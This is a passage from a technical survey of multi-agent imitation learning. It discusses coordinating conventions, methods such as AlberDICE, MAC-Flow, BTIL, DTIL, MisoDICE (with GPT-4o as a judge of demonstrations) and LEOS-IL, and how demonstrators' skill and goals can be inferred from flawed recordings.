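The first worker holds the ladder in 55% of recordings. The second holds it in 45%, more often than painting (30%) or drilling (25%). If each clone takes its worker's most common action, both hold the ladder (A, X) and nobody climbs, which no team ever did. Sampling each worker's action independently at its recorded frequency does better, producing a recorded pair 50.5% of the time.

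Tasks with many steps are often more forgiving, because the state soon shows which convention is in use. Once Ana has pulled in, Ben's clone can see that it should go. The damage is worst when agents have to commit at the same moment, before anything visible distinguishes the conventions. *AlberDICE* (Matsunaga, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses this in a test where two agents have to cross a narrow bridge in opposite directions. In the original version, the agents start off the bridge and can still solve the task optimally as long as at least one of them steps onto it. *AlberDICE* starts both agents on the bridge, so the only good joint first moves are for both to go left or both to go right.

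### What it takes to reproduce the mixture

Both examples defeat product policies, however flexible each agent's own policy is. To reproduce the mixture, something has to tie the agents' choices together when they act, as the road worker did for Ana and Ben. The simplest such thing is a random signal $z$ that every agent sees:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\sum_z p(z)\prod_i \pi_i(a_i\mid s,z)$$

In the obstacle example, $z$ is a fair coin. In the ladder example, $z$ only has to decide who holds the ladder, so a coin that comes up heads 55% of the time is enough. The climber can then choose between painting and drilling without telling anyone, and this reproduces the four shares in the table exactly. To share $z$ when they act, the agents need a broadcast or a random seed agreed in advance. Training is harder, because the recordings don't show which value of $z$ each team was using.

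Another option is to let agents choose in sequence, each seeing what the earlier ones have chosen:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\prod_i \pi_i(a_i\mid s,a_1,\dots,a_{i-1})$$

If the first worker draws A, the second paints with probability 30/55 and drills with probability 25/55. Conditioning each agent's choice on the earlier ones can represent any mixture, and training is ordinary supervised learning with a few extra inputs. But the agents need a message or a central controller at every step, and the last agent has to wait for all the others. If all agents see the same state and share a random seed, each can instead work out the earlier choices for itself, but this again relies on a shared signal.

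Diffusion and flow models generate the whole joint action at once. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from recorded actions, and acts by starting from pure noise and cleaning it up over several steps. A flow model learns a velocity $v$ that carries noise to actions. In the version that Lee, Lee and Zhang (2025), in *Multi-agent Coordination via Flow Matching*, use, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\| v(t,o,x^t)-(a-x^0)\big\|^2,\qquad x^t=(1-t)\,x^0+t\,a$$

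where $a$ is a recorded joint action, $x^0$ is random noise, $o$ is what all the agents observe and $t$ runs from 0 to 1. A single draw of noise determines everybody's action, so the model can produce left-left and right-right without producing left-right. To use it as it stands, one computer has to collect all the observations and run the network several times per decision. Alternatively, every agent can run an identical copy on the same observations and the same noise.

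An expressive model of this kind can still treat each agent separately. *OM2P* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives each agent its own flow policy, which sees only that agent's observation. Each policy can represent both "left" and "right", but nothing in it makes the agents choose the same side.

Lee and colleagues tested what happens when a joint model is split into separate policies. Their method, MAC-Flow, first clones a joint flow and then trains a one-step policy for each agent to copy it. The agents can then act alone, and in simulated StarCraft battles they made decisions about 14.5 times faster than diffusion methods. In a test designed to be hard, two agents had to take opposite actions, such as −1 and +1. The joint flow recovered both patterns, but the separate policies put their probability near the middle of the range, where neither pattern lies. One would expect this because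 the copying step minimises squared error. Each policy receives only its own agent's noise, which does not determine which pattern the joint model has drawn, so the prediction with the lowest error lies between the two.

The split does less harm when the agents' roles are stable. Lee and colleagues also had up to 40 agents cover a set of landmarks. The separate policies produced clean paths in that task because each agent only had to reproduce its own path.

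### Settling on one convention

Most users don't need the mixture. A team that always goes left is as good as one that alternates, and a product policy can represent it. The difficulty is getting all the agents to settle on the same convention from a fixed set of recordings. In *CODA*, Hedman, Tessera and colleagues (2026) call this strategy agreement and distinguish it from fine-tuning a strategy once the agents have agreed. They argue that wider data coverage alone does not produce agreement.

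AlberDICE, the method of Matsunaga and colleagues, does it by training one agent at a time. It assumes that all agents share a reward and that the recordings include it, so it is not pure imitation. While the other agents' policies $\pi_{-i}$ stay fixed, agent $i$ looks for the occupancy measure $d_i$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(s,a)]-\alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(d_i(s,a_i)\,\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\;\Big\|\;d^{D}(s,a_i,a_{-i})\Big)$$

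$d^D$ is the distribution of the data, and the second term is a penalty that grows as the team's joint behaviour moves away from $d^D$. The penalty applies to combinations of actions. Suppose agent 1 currently goes left more often than right. If agent 2 goes right, the pair will often produce left-right, which never appears in the data, so the penalty pushes agent 2 towards left. On the next turn, agent 1 then has a stronger reason to go left, and this continues until both always go left. A penalty on each agent's actions separately would not have this effect, because each agent went right in half the recordings.

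Matsunaga and colleagues prove that for small games this procedure converges to a Nash equilibrium of the game with the penalty included. They also note that the equilibrium reached depends on where the agents start and may not be the best one.

One of Matsunaga and colleagues' test games gives both agents a reward of 1 if one plays A and the other B, 0 if both play A, and −2 if both play B. If the data contain only the two good pairs, separately cloned agents choose at random and average 0. AlberDICE was the only method tested that settled on one good pair with certainty for all four datasets, including one that contained every pair. On the bridge, 500 recordings of optimal play, split between the two conventions, had an average return of −1.26. Clones trained on them averaged −2.21, and AlberDICE averaged −1.27. Adding 500 recordings of random play lowered the clones' average to −5.88 and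 AlberDICE's to −1.29.

It is less clear how much of AlberDICE's advantage on bigger tasks comes from better agreement. On a StarCraft map with eight agents, it won 67% of battles, against 48% for cloning. Matsunaga and colleagues also trained a detector of unusual joint actions and set it to flag 0.1% of those in the recorded data. It flagged 0.1% of the clones' joint actions and 4.8% of AlberDICE's. So the clones rarely produced unusual combinations on this map, and AlberDICE presumably won more because it could use the rewards.

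Qiao and colleagues get agents' actions to agree by having the agents choose in sequence, but only during training. For each agent, a diffusion model learns which actions are likely given the actions of the agents before it in the order. Each update then moves the agent towards higher estimated reward and towards actions that are likely given what its predecessors now do. After training, each agent acts independently. They tested the method, OMSD, in a game where two agents each pick a number and the reward is the product. The training data was a million joint actions drawn from around (0.8, 0.8) and (−0.8, −0.8). OMSD scored 1 in every run, as did a learner that controlled both agents. Methods that kept each agent close to its own recorded actions scored 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1, as would happen if half the runs ended on matching signs and half on opposite ones. Like AlberDICE,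 OMSD needs rewards to learn from.

Some conventions require agents to do different things, and agents may need randomness to settle on one. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) studies agents that run identical copies of one network and have to pick different actions. If the network is deterministic and the agents receive the same inputs, they always pick the same action. The paper's method, Diamond Attention, succeeded 100% of the time with two agents and two actions, while an ablated version succeeded 50% of the time, the same as random choice. Diamond Attention also reached 100% with three agents and three actions, but not when training had used only two of the agents.

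### Inferring the plan behind each recording

A learner without rewards can try to infer which plan or convention produced each demonstration. If it succeeds, it no longer has to average over different plans or conventions. Traffic models similarly infer latent driving styles.

The Bayesian Team Imitation Learner (BTIL; Seo and Unhelkar, 2022) models each team member $i$ as having a hidden mental state $x_i$, such as the box they mean to fetch next. The member takes action $a_i$ in situation $s$ with probability $\pi_i(a_i\mid s,x_i)$. After each step the mental state may change, with a probability that depends on the previous mental state, the situation and everyone's latest actions. Two members can therefore have different boxes in mind, and either can change plans on seeing where the other is heading. A minority of the recordings are labeled with the mental states.

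The algorithm alternates between two calculations. Given its current estimate $q$ of who had which plan at each step, it counts how often each member took each action in each situation under each plan:

$$w_i(s,x,a)=u_a+\sum_{\text{recordings}}\;\sum_t q(x_i^t=x)\,\mathbb{1}[s^t=s,\;a_i^t=a]$$

The constant $u_a$ comes from the prior and keeps rare cases from getting extreme probabilities. These counts determine the policies, and similar counts determine how plans change. The algorithm then goes forwards and backwards through each recording to recompute $q$ from what happened before and after each step. It repeats this cycle until the estimates settle. The labels keep the hidden states tied to real boxes, since otherwise "plan 3" could stand for anything.

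Seo and Unhelkar tested BTIL on two tasks, each with two agents on a small grid. In Movers, the agents must carry heavy boxes together. In Cleanup, each agent can carry a bag alone, so the two should pick different bags. Simulated teams supplied 200 training recordings per task, 20 of them labeled. By Seo and Unhelkar's definition, 49% of the Movers recordings and 7% of the Cleanup recordings were suboptimal.

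The main measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence between true and learned action probabilities, which is 0 for a perfect copy. Trained on only the 20 labelled Movers recordings and given how plans change, BTIL scored 0.07 for both agents. With the same labels, cloning scored 0.15 and multi-agent GAIL 0.21 and 0.24, both worse than the 0.14 of a policy that acts uniformly at random. In Cleanup, cloning was nearly as good as BTIL for one agent and slightly better for the other. Adding the 180 unlabelled recordings, which the baselines couldn't use, lowered BTIL's divergence to 0.05 in Movers and to 0.07 and 0.04 for the two agents in Cleanup. BTIL did about as well when it had to learn how plans change.

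Another experiment paired each of 33 people with a programmed partner. The interface asked participants to select their destination, which gave true labels for 66 Movers and 99 Cleanup recordings. Nobody knows a person's true policy, so Seo and Unhelkar measured only how often BTIL got the destination wrong. With labels on 20% of the training recordings, it was wrong at 20% of steps in Movers and 42% in Cleanup, compared with 72% and 77% for a random policy.

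BTIL doesn't scale well. It keeps a table entry for every situation, and each pass through the data takes time proportional to $|X|^{2n}$ for $n$ agents with $|X|$ mental states each. With five mental states, that factor is 625 for two agents and 390,625 for four.

### From tables to neural networks

Their Deep Team Imitation Learner (DTIL), from 2025, removes both limits. Each agent has two neural-network policies. The high-level policy picks the next subtask from the agent's own observation and current subtask, and the low-level policy picks actions for that subtask. In each round, DTIL infers the most likely sequence of subtasks for every recording, runs the current agents in the environment, and then updates both levels to bring their occupancy measures closer to those of the demonstrators. Inferring subtasks for each agent separately takes time proportional to $n|X|^2$, which is 100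 for four agents with five subtasks. DTIL needs an environment to run the agents in, and somebody has to specify the possible subtasks beforehand.

Seo and Unhelkar used six tasks with 50 training recordings each. Four of the tasks had two agents and simulated demonstrators who actually followed subtasks. These were Movers, a rescue task called Flood, and two versions of the conveyor-belt problem, one with two places to work and one with three. The table shows average task reward over three trials. One of the baselines, Independent IQ-Learn, trains each agent separately with a single-agent method that matches occupancy measures, and it does not model subtasks.

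| | Two workplaces | Three workplaces | Movers | Flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | 24.1 | 28.7 | −99 | 4.6 |
| Behaviour cloning | 9.6 | 11.8 | −150 | 0.0 |
| Multi-agent GAIL | 6.9 | 10.4 | −150 | 4.5 |
| Independent IQ-Learn | 14.7 | 27.8 | −107 | 5.6 |
| DTIL, no labels | 16.8 | 27.0 | −108 | 5.4 |
| DTIL, 20% labelled | 21.6 | 27.3 | −99 | 4.9 |

BTIL scored −150 in Movers and 0.6 in Flood, even with labels. It had estimated action probabilities accurately in the earlier experiments, but the teams it produced here could not do the tasks. This is probably because BTIL trains without interacting with the environment, so its policies drift from the demonstrated behaviour, as they do in behavioural cloning.

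Independent IQ-Learn does not model different plans, yet it does about as well as unlabelled DTIL on three of the four tasks, and with two workplaces the difference is within the noise. Seo and Unhelkar suggest that these tasks are simple enough for such a method to extract one good solution from the mixed recordings. If so, practising together was enough for the agents to settle on a solution, and separating the plans added little to the score.

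In the other two tasks, teams of five fought StarCraft battles. DTIL and independent IQ-Learn both won 47% of them, though DTIL had a somewhat higher reward. Multi-agent GAIL won 27%, and cloning won 7% to 17%. These demonstrations came from a policy trained by reinforcement learning with no built-in subtasks, so we can learn little from them about pooling teams with different conventions.

DTIL is more useful for identifying what team members are doing. With 20% of recordings labelled, it identified the right subtask at 72% to 78% of steps in the conveyor-belt tasks and Movers, and at about 60% in Flood. Guessing would be right 25% to 50% of the time, depending on the task. BTIL did better in Movers, at about 90%.

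### Which style should a new team follow?

Neither method can identify which of the plans it separates is better. Nothing in the obstacle recordings favours left over right, and a style's frequency can mislead. Lee and colleagues built a small game in which both agents earn a reward of 2 if both play action 1, and a reward of 1 if only one of them does. Nearly all the recordings showed the outcome with a reward of 1. A cloned joint flow reproduced those frequencies and gave almost no probability to the rare, better pair of actions. Separate policies that were also trained with the rewards gave that pair much more probability.

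Checking whether team members' inferred plans agree can reveal bad teamwork without rewards, but only if somebody already knows what the task requires. The check would work in Movers, where two people heading for different boxes get nowhere, but it would give exactly the wrong answer in Cleanup, where it is wasteful for both to head for the same bag.

A new team also has to agree on a plan, and BTIL and DTIL leave this partly to chance. BTIL draws each member's first mental state separately. If three boxes are equally popular, two learned agents will start out for the same one only a third of the time, even if every recorded pair had agreed on a box before starting. This is the obstacle problem with plans instead of actions, though it is less severe because an agent can notice where its partner is going and switch. Seo and Unhelkar did this deliberately, to model teams whose members start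 with different ideas. But agents meant to work well as a team still need a shared signal or a rule for choosing a plan.

With a stranger as partner, there may be no chance to agree on either. The usual test is cross-play, in which agents from separately trained teams swap partners. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) defines the score for two teams of two as

$$J_{\mathrm{XP}}(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\tfrac12\Big[J(\pi_1^1,\pi_2^2)+J(\pi_2^1,\pi_1^2)\Big]$$

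where $\pi_j^i$ is the agent that team $j$ trained for position $i$, and $J$ is the return the pair earns. A team that always goes left and a team that always goes right each score perfectly on their own and zero in cross-play. AlberDICE could produce either team, depending on its starting point.

Seo and Unhelkar's main evaluations don't test learned policies with unfamiliar partners. They scored BTIL on how well it predicted actions and plans. The people in that experiment worked with an unfamiliar partner, but that partner was a program written to collect the data, not a learned policy. DTIL's agents played only with teammates trained alongside them. In principle, an agent could use either model to infer a stranger's plan and adapt to it. But the reported accuracies are probably too optimistic for that use, because they come from complete recordings, where later steps help to explain earlier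 ones. An agent working with a stranger can use only the steps so far, and has none at the first move.

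## Can the learner tell good demonstrations from bad ones without rewards?

Sorting recordings by plan or convention still leaves open which group to copy. Suppose that in 80% of the recordings from the narrow road both drivers stop and wait, while in 20% one of them drives through. The 20% could be skilled drivers among timid ones, or reckless drivers who ignored a flood. Write the data as a mixture of two ways of driving, A and B:

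$$\rho = 0.2\,\rho^{A} + 0.8\,\rho^{B}$$

Swapping the labels "good" and "bad" leaves $\rho$ unchanged, so no algorithm can work out the right labels from $\rho$ alone, however many recordings it has. Any method that separates good from bad must get information from somewhere else. It may assume that most of the data are good, which here would mean copying the timid drivers. Other methods use somebody's judgement of the recordings, the demonstrators' identities, or their skill ratings.

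### A language model as judge

*MisoDICE* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) uses information from a language model to tell good demonstrations from bad ones. The learner receives unlabelled recordings of cooperating teams, a few expert and most poor. It first picks out the recordings that look expert, then imitates those while making some use of the rest. The main tests are StarCraft battles in which each agent controls one unit and the team fights the game's built-in opponent.

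For each map, the method draws 2,000 random pairs of recordings and asks OpenAI's GPT-4o which of the two is better. The prompts follow those of Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025) in *O-MAPL*. Their sample prompt concerns a battle of five marines against six. In one recording, two marines survive and five enemies die. In the other, all five marines and four enemies die. The prompt lists every unit's remaining health and the length of the battle, and gives the objective of defeating all the enemies while keeping as many allies as possible alive.

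GPT-4o receives the goal and something close to a final score, so it doesn't have to infer from behaviour what good play is. This makes it a cheap substitute for a reward function (labelling all 19 maps in the O-MAPL experiments cost about $42). If nobody can state a task's goal in a prompt, the method would have little basis for telling good demonstrations from bad ones.

With 1,200 recordings there are 719,400 possible pairs, so 2,000 comparisons cover about 0.3% of them, and only around 28% of random pairs set an expert recording against a poor one. To get a score for every recording, MisoDICE trains O-MAPL on the comparisons. O-MAPL assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring recording $\sigma_1$ to $\sigma_2$ depends on their total rewards $R$:

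$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2)=\frac{e^{R(\sigma_1)}}{e^{R(\sigma_1)}+e^{R(\sigma_2)}}$$

O-MAPL learns $Q(s,a)$, the value of taking joint action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$, the value of the state itself. It then derives the reward from these values as $r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$, where $s'$ is the next state. O-MAPL was designed to train policies from preferences, but MisoDICE uses it to label recordings. MisoDICE sums the recovered rewards in each recording, ranks the recordings by their totals, and labels the top 200 as expert.

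Some evidence suggests that GPT-4o's judgements are useful. In the O-MAPL experiments, Bui and colleagues compared them with a rule that prefers whichever recording comes from the better dataset (expert over medium, medium over poor). Policies trained to imitate the preferred recordings won more battles on all 19 maps when GPT-4o chose the recordings than when the rule did, for example 48.4% against 38.1% on a map with five units a side. This is probably because GPT-4o sees how each battle ended, and a team from the better dataset can still play badly in a particular battle.

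### Copying the selected recordings

Let $\rho^E$ be the occupancy measure of the selected recordings and $\rho^U$ that of the whole pool. MisoDICE looks for a joint policy that minimises

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho^\pi\,\|\,\rho^E)+\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho^\pi\,\|\,\rho^U)$$

The first divergence pulls the learner towards the selected recordings, while the second keeps it near the pool, which covers more situations. In the main experiments $\alpha$ is only 0.05, and setting it to zero lowers the average return slightly, from 9.7 to 9.3.

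The ratio $\rho^E/\rho^U$ comes from a discriminator trained to tell selected state-action pairs from the pool. If the selected recordings make up a sixth of the data, a pair that occurs only in them has a ratio of 6, and a pair that never occurs in them has a ratio of 0. The logarithm of this ratio acts as a reward. A value function $\nu$ then carries the reward back to earlier steps, and the result determines how much weight $w$ each recorded pair receives:

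$$A(s,a)=\log\frac{\rho^E(s,a)}{\rho^U(s,a)}+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s')]-\nu(s),\qquad w(s,a)=\exp\!\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{1+\alpha}-1\right)$$

A joint action gets a large weight if it is typical of the selected recordings or leads to situations that are. Finally, each agent clones its own recorded actions, using these weights:

$$\max_{\pi_i}\ \sum_{(s,a)} w(s,a)\,\log \pi_i(a_i\mid s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is what agent $i$ observes. Unlike multi-agent GAIL, none of this requires practice in the environment.

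With 20 agents, the joint situation is too complicated to learn $\nu$ as a single function. MisoDICE instead computes a value $\nu_i$ from each agent's observation and combines these values linearly, $\nu=\phi_0+\sum_i \phi_i\nu_i$. Bui and colleagues prove that the training objective is then convex in the agents' values, so it has no poor local optimum in those values. The objective loses this property if the mixing network has several layers. The weights $\phi_i$ can also change with the situation, which helps in practice, since a version that simply added the agents' values won fewer battles on nearly every map.

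All agents share the weight $w$, but the result is still a product policy, so the clones can fail to coordinate if the selected teams followed different conventions.

### How much of the experts' skill came back

Each StarCraft dataset contained 200 expert and 1,000 poor recordings, shuffled together. The table gives the percentage of battles won on some of the maps. Protoss, Terran and Zerg are the game's three factions. "Separate imitation" trains each agent independently with the single-agent method that MisoDICE builds on. "Reward, then training" fits a reward function to GPT-4o's preferences, then trains a policy to maximise that reward.

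| | Protoss, 5 v 5 | Protoss, 20 v 20 | Terran, 5 v 5 | Terran, 20 v 20 | Zerg, 5 v 5 | Zerg, 20 v 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning everything | 13.8 | 4.5 | 10.1 | 4.5 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Cloning only the selected recordings | 14.2 | 7.0 | 13.7 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 1.3 |
| O-MAPL's own policy | 14.1 | 3.1 | 10.2 | 4.7 | 6.2 | 0.0 |
| Reward, then training | 15.6 | 8.6 | 9.7 | 7.1 | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| Separate imitation | 12.4 | 5.2 | 10.6 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
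| MisoDICE | 20.7 | 11.0 | 14.2 | 8.8 | 7.9 | 2.4 |

MisoDICE had the best or tied-best average return on all 19 maps, but it lost most of its battles. On the largest maps, with 20 units against 23, it won under 4% of battles.

The MisoDICE paper doesn't give the return of the expert recordings, but averages in the O-MAPL paper provide a lower bound. They cover pools of poor, medium and expert recordings from the collections that MisoDICE drew on, and the expert recordings should average at least as much as the whole pool. In the battle of five marines against six, the pool averaged 13.3 and MisoDICE earned 7.3, so it recovered at most 55% of the experts' return. The same calculation gives at most 77% on the smallest Protoss map. MisoDICE beat the pool's average on only one of the 19 maps, the one with two agents.

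Better data would have helped far more than a better method. On the smallest Protoss map, O-MAPL's policy won 61.5% of battles when trained on the data from its own paper and 14.1% when trained on the MisoDICE data. *ComaDICE* (2024), which studies learning from recordings with rewards, reports that plain cloning of medium-quality teams won 36.9% on that map. These figures come from different experiments, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a thousand medium-quality recordings are more useful than 200 excellent ones hidden among a thousand bad ones.

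### What helped the sorting

MisoDICE has to decide how many of the top-ranked recordings to call expert, and in the main experiments it took 200, the true number. Bui and colleagues also tried other cut-offs. Averaged over the 19 maps, their results are:

| Recordings called expert | 50 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 8.5 | 9.7 | 8.3 | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Battles won | 3.0% | 7.4% | 3.8% | 4.1% | 2.6% |

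Cloning the whole pool without labels earned a return of 6.9 and won 4.1% of battles. With a cut-off of 400, MisoDICE still earned a higher return than this baseline but no longer won more battles. Someone with a real dataset would not know the right cut-off, and without rewards or a simulator they could not try several and keep the best.

Perfect labels would have added little. When the learner received the true division into expert and poor recordings, its average return was 10.1 and it won 7.9% of battles. A stronger judge than GPT-4o could therefore improve these results only slightly, although a weaker one did worse (GPT-4o-mini's labels gave a 4.6% win rate). However, the average return of cloning the whole pool also rose between the two experiments, from 6.9 to 8.9, even though that baseline is meant to ignore the labels. The runs probably differed in some other way too, so it is hard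 to say how much the labels themselves contributed.

GPT-4o could not judge a second group of tasks, in which several agents jointly control a simulated robot, because the recordings contain little that it can interpret. Bui and colleagues instead preferred whichever recording had the higher return, which requires the rewards that the method was supposed to do without. Even with this information, MisoDICE scored only 207 on the hopping robot and −72 on the running one, where the pools in the O-MAPL paper averaged 1,354 and 1,641. On the four-legged robot, it scored 2,026, above the pool's average of 1,515.

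The bad recordings were also unusually easy to separate because they came from weaker trained agents, which left two distinct groups with nothing in between. Recordings of people would include play of intermediate quality. A team might play well for ten minutes and then lose concentration, or win with a plan that looks clumsy until the last moment. Both cases would be harder for a judge that sees mainly the final state.

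### Knowing who made each recording

Many datasets record who gave each demonstration, even when nobody has judged its quality. If the demonstrators differ in skill, comparing them can provide some evidence about which actions are good. Most research on such comparisons concerns single agents.

An early example is ILEED, published in 2022, whose name stands for imitation learning by estimating expertise of demonstrators. As Pan and colleagues describe it, ILEED estimates a shared good policy together with each demonstrator's expertise, which may vary from state to state. When demonstrators are not acting expertly, the model assumes that they choose uniformly at random. With $e_i(s)$ for demonstrator $i$'s expertise in state $s$, this amounts to

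$$\pi_i(a\mid s)=e_i(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)+\frac{1-e_i(s)}{|A|}$$

The learner tells good demonstrations from bad by assuming that skilled demonstrators act more consistently than unskilled ones. This is reasonable for beginners who press buttons at random, but the learner would mistake Ben for an expert because he makes the same error every time, stopping far too early.

LEOS-IL, Pan and colleagues' method, allows bad behaviour to be consistent. It assumes that all demonstrators mix the same good behaviour with the same bad behaviour, and that the good behaviour makes up an unknown share $\alpha_i$ of demonstrator $i$'s data. It trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each state-action pair, then converts the prediction into a score for the pair.

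Suppose two drivers supply equal amounts of data and their expertise levels are 0.9 and 0.1. A pair that only good driving produces comes from the first driver with probability 0.9, and a pair that only bad driving produces comes from that driver with probability 0.1. If $f$ is the probability that a pair is good, the classifier's ideal output is

$$p = 0.1 + 0.8f$$

so an output of 0.74 means a score of 0.8. Weak demonstrators can also be informative. If their levels are 0.15 and 0.05, a pair from good driving is still three times as likely to come from the better driver.

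The conversion requires the expertise levels, which nobody knows. LEOS-IL starts with random guesses between 0.1 and 0.9 and uses them to train the scoring model. It then resets each demonstrator's level to the share of their pairs that score above 0.5, and repeats. The theorem that guarantees correct scores assumes that the levels used in the conversion are correct, but the data may not determine them. If one driver goes 60% of the time and the other 40%, the levels could be 0.6 and 0.4 if good drivers always go, or 1 and 0 if good drivers go 60% of the time.

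Even when the procedure separates the two behaviours, it cannot tell which one is good, for the reason given at the start of this section. Pan and colleagues therefore ask an expert, whose answer decides whether the learner copies the good drivers or the bad ones. They say a single query is enough in their setting.

A second stage converts the scores into a reward, $-\log(1-f)$, for training a policy in the environment, and new experience from the learner helps correct the scoring model. The paper acknowledges that this creates another risk, because the policy may keep returning to a few high-scoring situations instead of reproducing good behaviour as a whole. In simulated control tasks, LEOS-IL outperformed the methods it was compared with, both when demonstrators' expertise ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 and when it ranged only from 0.05 to 0.15. It performed about as well as methods trained only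 on the optimal data.

If this approach were applied to teams, and some teams always went left round the obstacle while others always went right, the model would have to treat one convention as bad. The expert's single answer would favour whichever side happened to come up in the query.

### Recorded skill ratings

Chess players come with ratings, so a learner doesn't have to estimate their expertise. In the Elo system, a player rated $R_A$ has an expected score against one rated $R_B$ of

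$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

where a win counts 1 and a draw one half. A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with games in place of GPT-4o's comparisons. A rating therefore carries reward information, condensed from many wins and losses into one number per player.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young et al., 2020) used ratings to train Maia, nine models that predict human chess moves. Each learned from players in a different rating band, from about 1100 to 1900, and was most accurate for players near that band. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine models with a single network that takes both players' ratings as inputs. It learns $\pi(a\mid s,\text{own rating},\text{opponent's rating})$, and the user chooses the skill level to imitate.

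Conditioning the model on player ratings lets it use weak players' games instead of discarding them. It can learn from these games what all players have in common, while associating the mistakes in them with low ratings. It can also imitate a weak player on purpose, which is useful for a training partner. But a rating describes a player's average play, so the model still treats a strong player's blunders as strong play. Asking for a rating higher than any in the data is extrapolation, which belongs with methods for surpassing the demonstrators.

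Drivers and warehouse teams rarely have skill ratings like those in chess. When a team does have a rating, it applies to the team as a whole.

### Who in the team was at fault?

In a team, one weak member can spoil the work of several strong ones. Suppose a task succeeds only if all five members do their parts, and each member's success is independent of the others'. A team with four members who succeed 95% of the time and one who succeeds 50% of the time completes the task in $0.95^4\times 0.5\approx 41\%$ of attempts. A team of five mediocre members who each succeed 85% of the time completes it in $0.85^5\approx 44\%$. Ranking the recordings by success would therefore favour the mediocre team, and a strict cut-off could discard four of the best demonstrators in the data.

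The opposite mistake is also possible, because a weak agent's actions can end up in the expert set when its teammates are strong. MisoDICE's weight $w(s,a)$ can change from step to step, but it is the same for every agent at a given step. If Ana does something excellent while Ben does something foolish, the learner can't copy Ana's action without also copying Ben's.

Separate imitation, the baseline in the StarCraft tests, gives each agent its own weights. It lost to MisoDICE on every map shown above, but this is weak evidence about whether separate weights help identify which agents performed badly. Both methods started from the same ranking of whole recordings, and the expert and poor recordings came from whole teams of stronger or weaker trained agents. The tests did not deliberately mix strong and weak teammates, whom separate scores could have distinguished.

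Scoring state-action pairs can also give a good team member a low score because of a partner's mistake. When Ben barges in and the cars end up nose to nose, Ana may reverse out skilfully. Two good drivers would never get into that position, so her manoeuvre appears only in bad recordings. MisoDICE and LEOS-IL both compare how often pairs occur in good and bad data, so both would tend to score it low. The learner then loses the kind of recording it would need to learn to respond well when a partner deviates.

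*Select to Perfect* (Franzmeyer et al., 2024) scores each group member separately by their exchange value, which is the expected change in the group's score when that member replaces a randomly chosen one. Suppose that Ana and Ben together score 10, Ana and Carl 11, and Ben and Carl 5. If Ana replaces Carl as Ben's partner, the score rises by 5, and if she replaces Ben as Carl's partner, it rises by 6, so her exchange value is the average, 5.5. The same calculation gives −3.5 for Ben and −2 for Carl. The learner can then imitate Ana even in her recordings with Ben.

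The method still needs a score for each group, which could come from a judge such as GPT-4o. It also needs people to change partners often enough for the comparison. If Ana and Ben appear only with each other, their score of 10 could mean that they are equally good drivers or that Ana is brilliant and makes up for Ben.

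## Can the demonstrators' goals be inferred from flawed behaviour?

A learner that copies its demonstrators perfectly also copies their mistakes. Inverse reinforcement learning may avoid this by inferring the demonstrators' goals from their behaviour. In the village where both drivers always wait, a learner that inferred that they want to get home could ignore their habits and train new drivers to pursue that goal properly. But this inference requires a theory of how goals lead to flawed behaviour, and the inferred goals depend heavily on that theory.

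### Preferences, noise and beliefs

The usual theory is Boltzmann rationality, the noisy-choice model described earlier. For a single choice, the probability of an option $a$ with utility $u(a)$ is

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\lambda u(a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\lambda u(a')}}$$

A larger $\lambda$ means fewer mistakes. With two options, the log-odds of choosing A are $\lambda\,(u(A)-u(B))$.

Someone who chooses A 73% of the time has log-odds of about 1. The utility difference could be 10 with $\lambda=0.1$, or 0.5 with $\lambda=2$. A strong preference with a lot of noise produces the same choice frequencies as a weak preference with little noise, and more recordings of the same choice only make the 73% estimate more precise.

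This matters when a learner weighs one person's interests against another's. If Ana is careful and Ben is careless, a learner that assumes the same $\lambda$ for both will infer that Ben cares less about everything. It doesn't matter for retraining one agent alone, because doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged.

In a game, beliefs about the other player are a third explanation. Suppose that Ben always waits on the narrow road and Ana goes 73% of the time. With the payoffs used earlier (−4 each if both go, 1 for letting the other through), all three rows below fit:

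| Ana's reward for passing | $\lambda$ | How often she thinks Ben goes | How often she would go if paid 1 extra for going | How often she would go if sure that Ben waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | never | 82% | 73% |
| 1 | 1 | never | 88% | 73% |
| 2 | 2 | 21% | 95% | 98% |

The last two columns show experiments that would separate the explanations. A fixed set of recordings usually contains neither.

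Mistaken beliefs could also explain the drivers' behaviour in the village. Waiting is the best choice for a driver who expects the other to go more than 2/7 of the time, so two drivers who each expect the other to barge in will both wait, although both want to get through. A learner that assumes their beliefs are correct would conclude that they prefer waiting. Bergerson's review *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which is about suboptimal demonstrations and alternatives to Nash equilibrium, lists a method that infers drivers' rewards together with their "latent intelligence levels".

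### Equilibrium among noisy players

Quantal response equilibrium extends the noisy-choice model to games. Each player chooses noisily, and an action's utility is its expected return given the other players' actual, noisy behaviour. One such equilibrium on the one-decision road with $\lambda=1$ has Ana going 87% of the time and Ben about 2%. Ben makes fewer mistakes because going when Ana goes lowers his return by 5, while waiting when Ben waits lowers hers by only 2. Researchers use a similar noisy equilibrium for very large populations.

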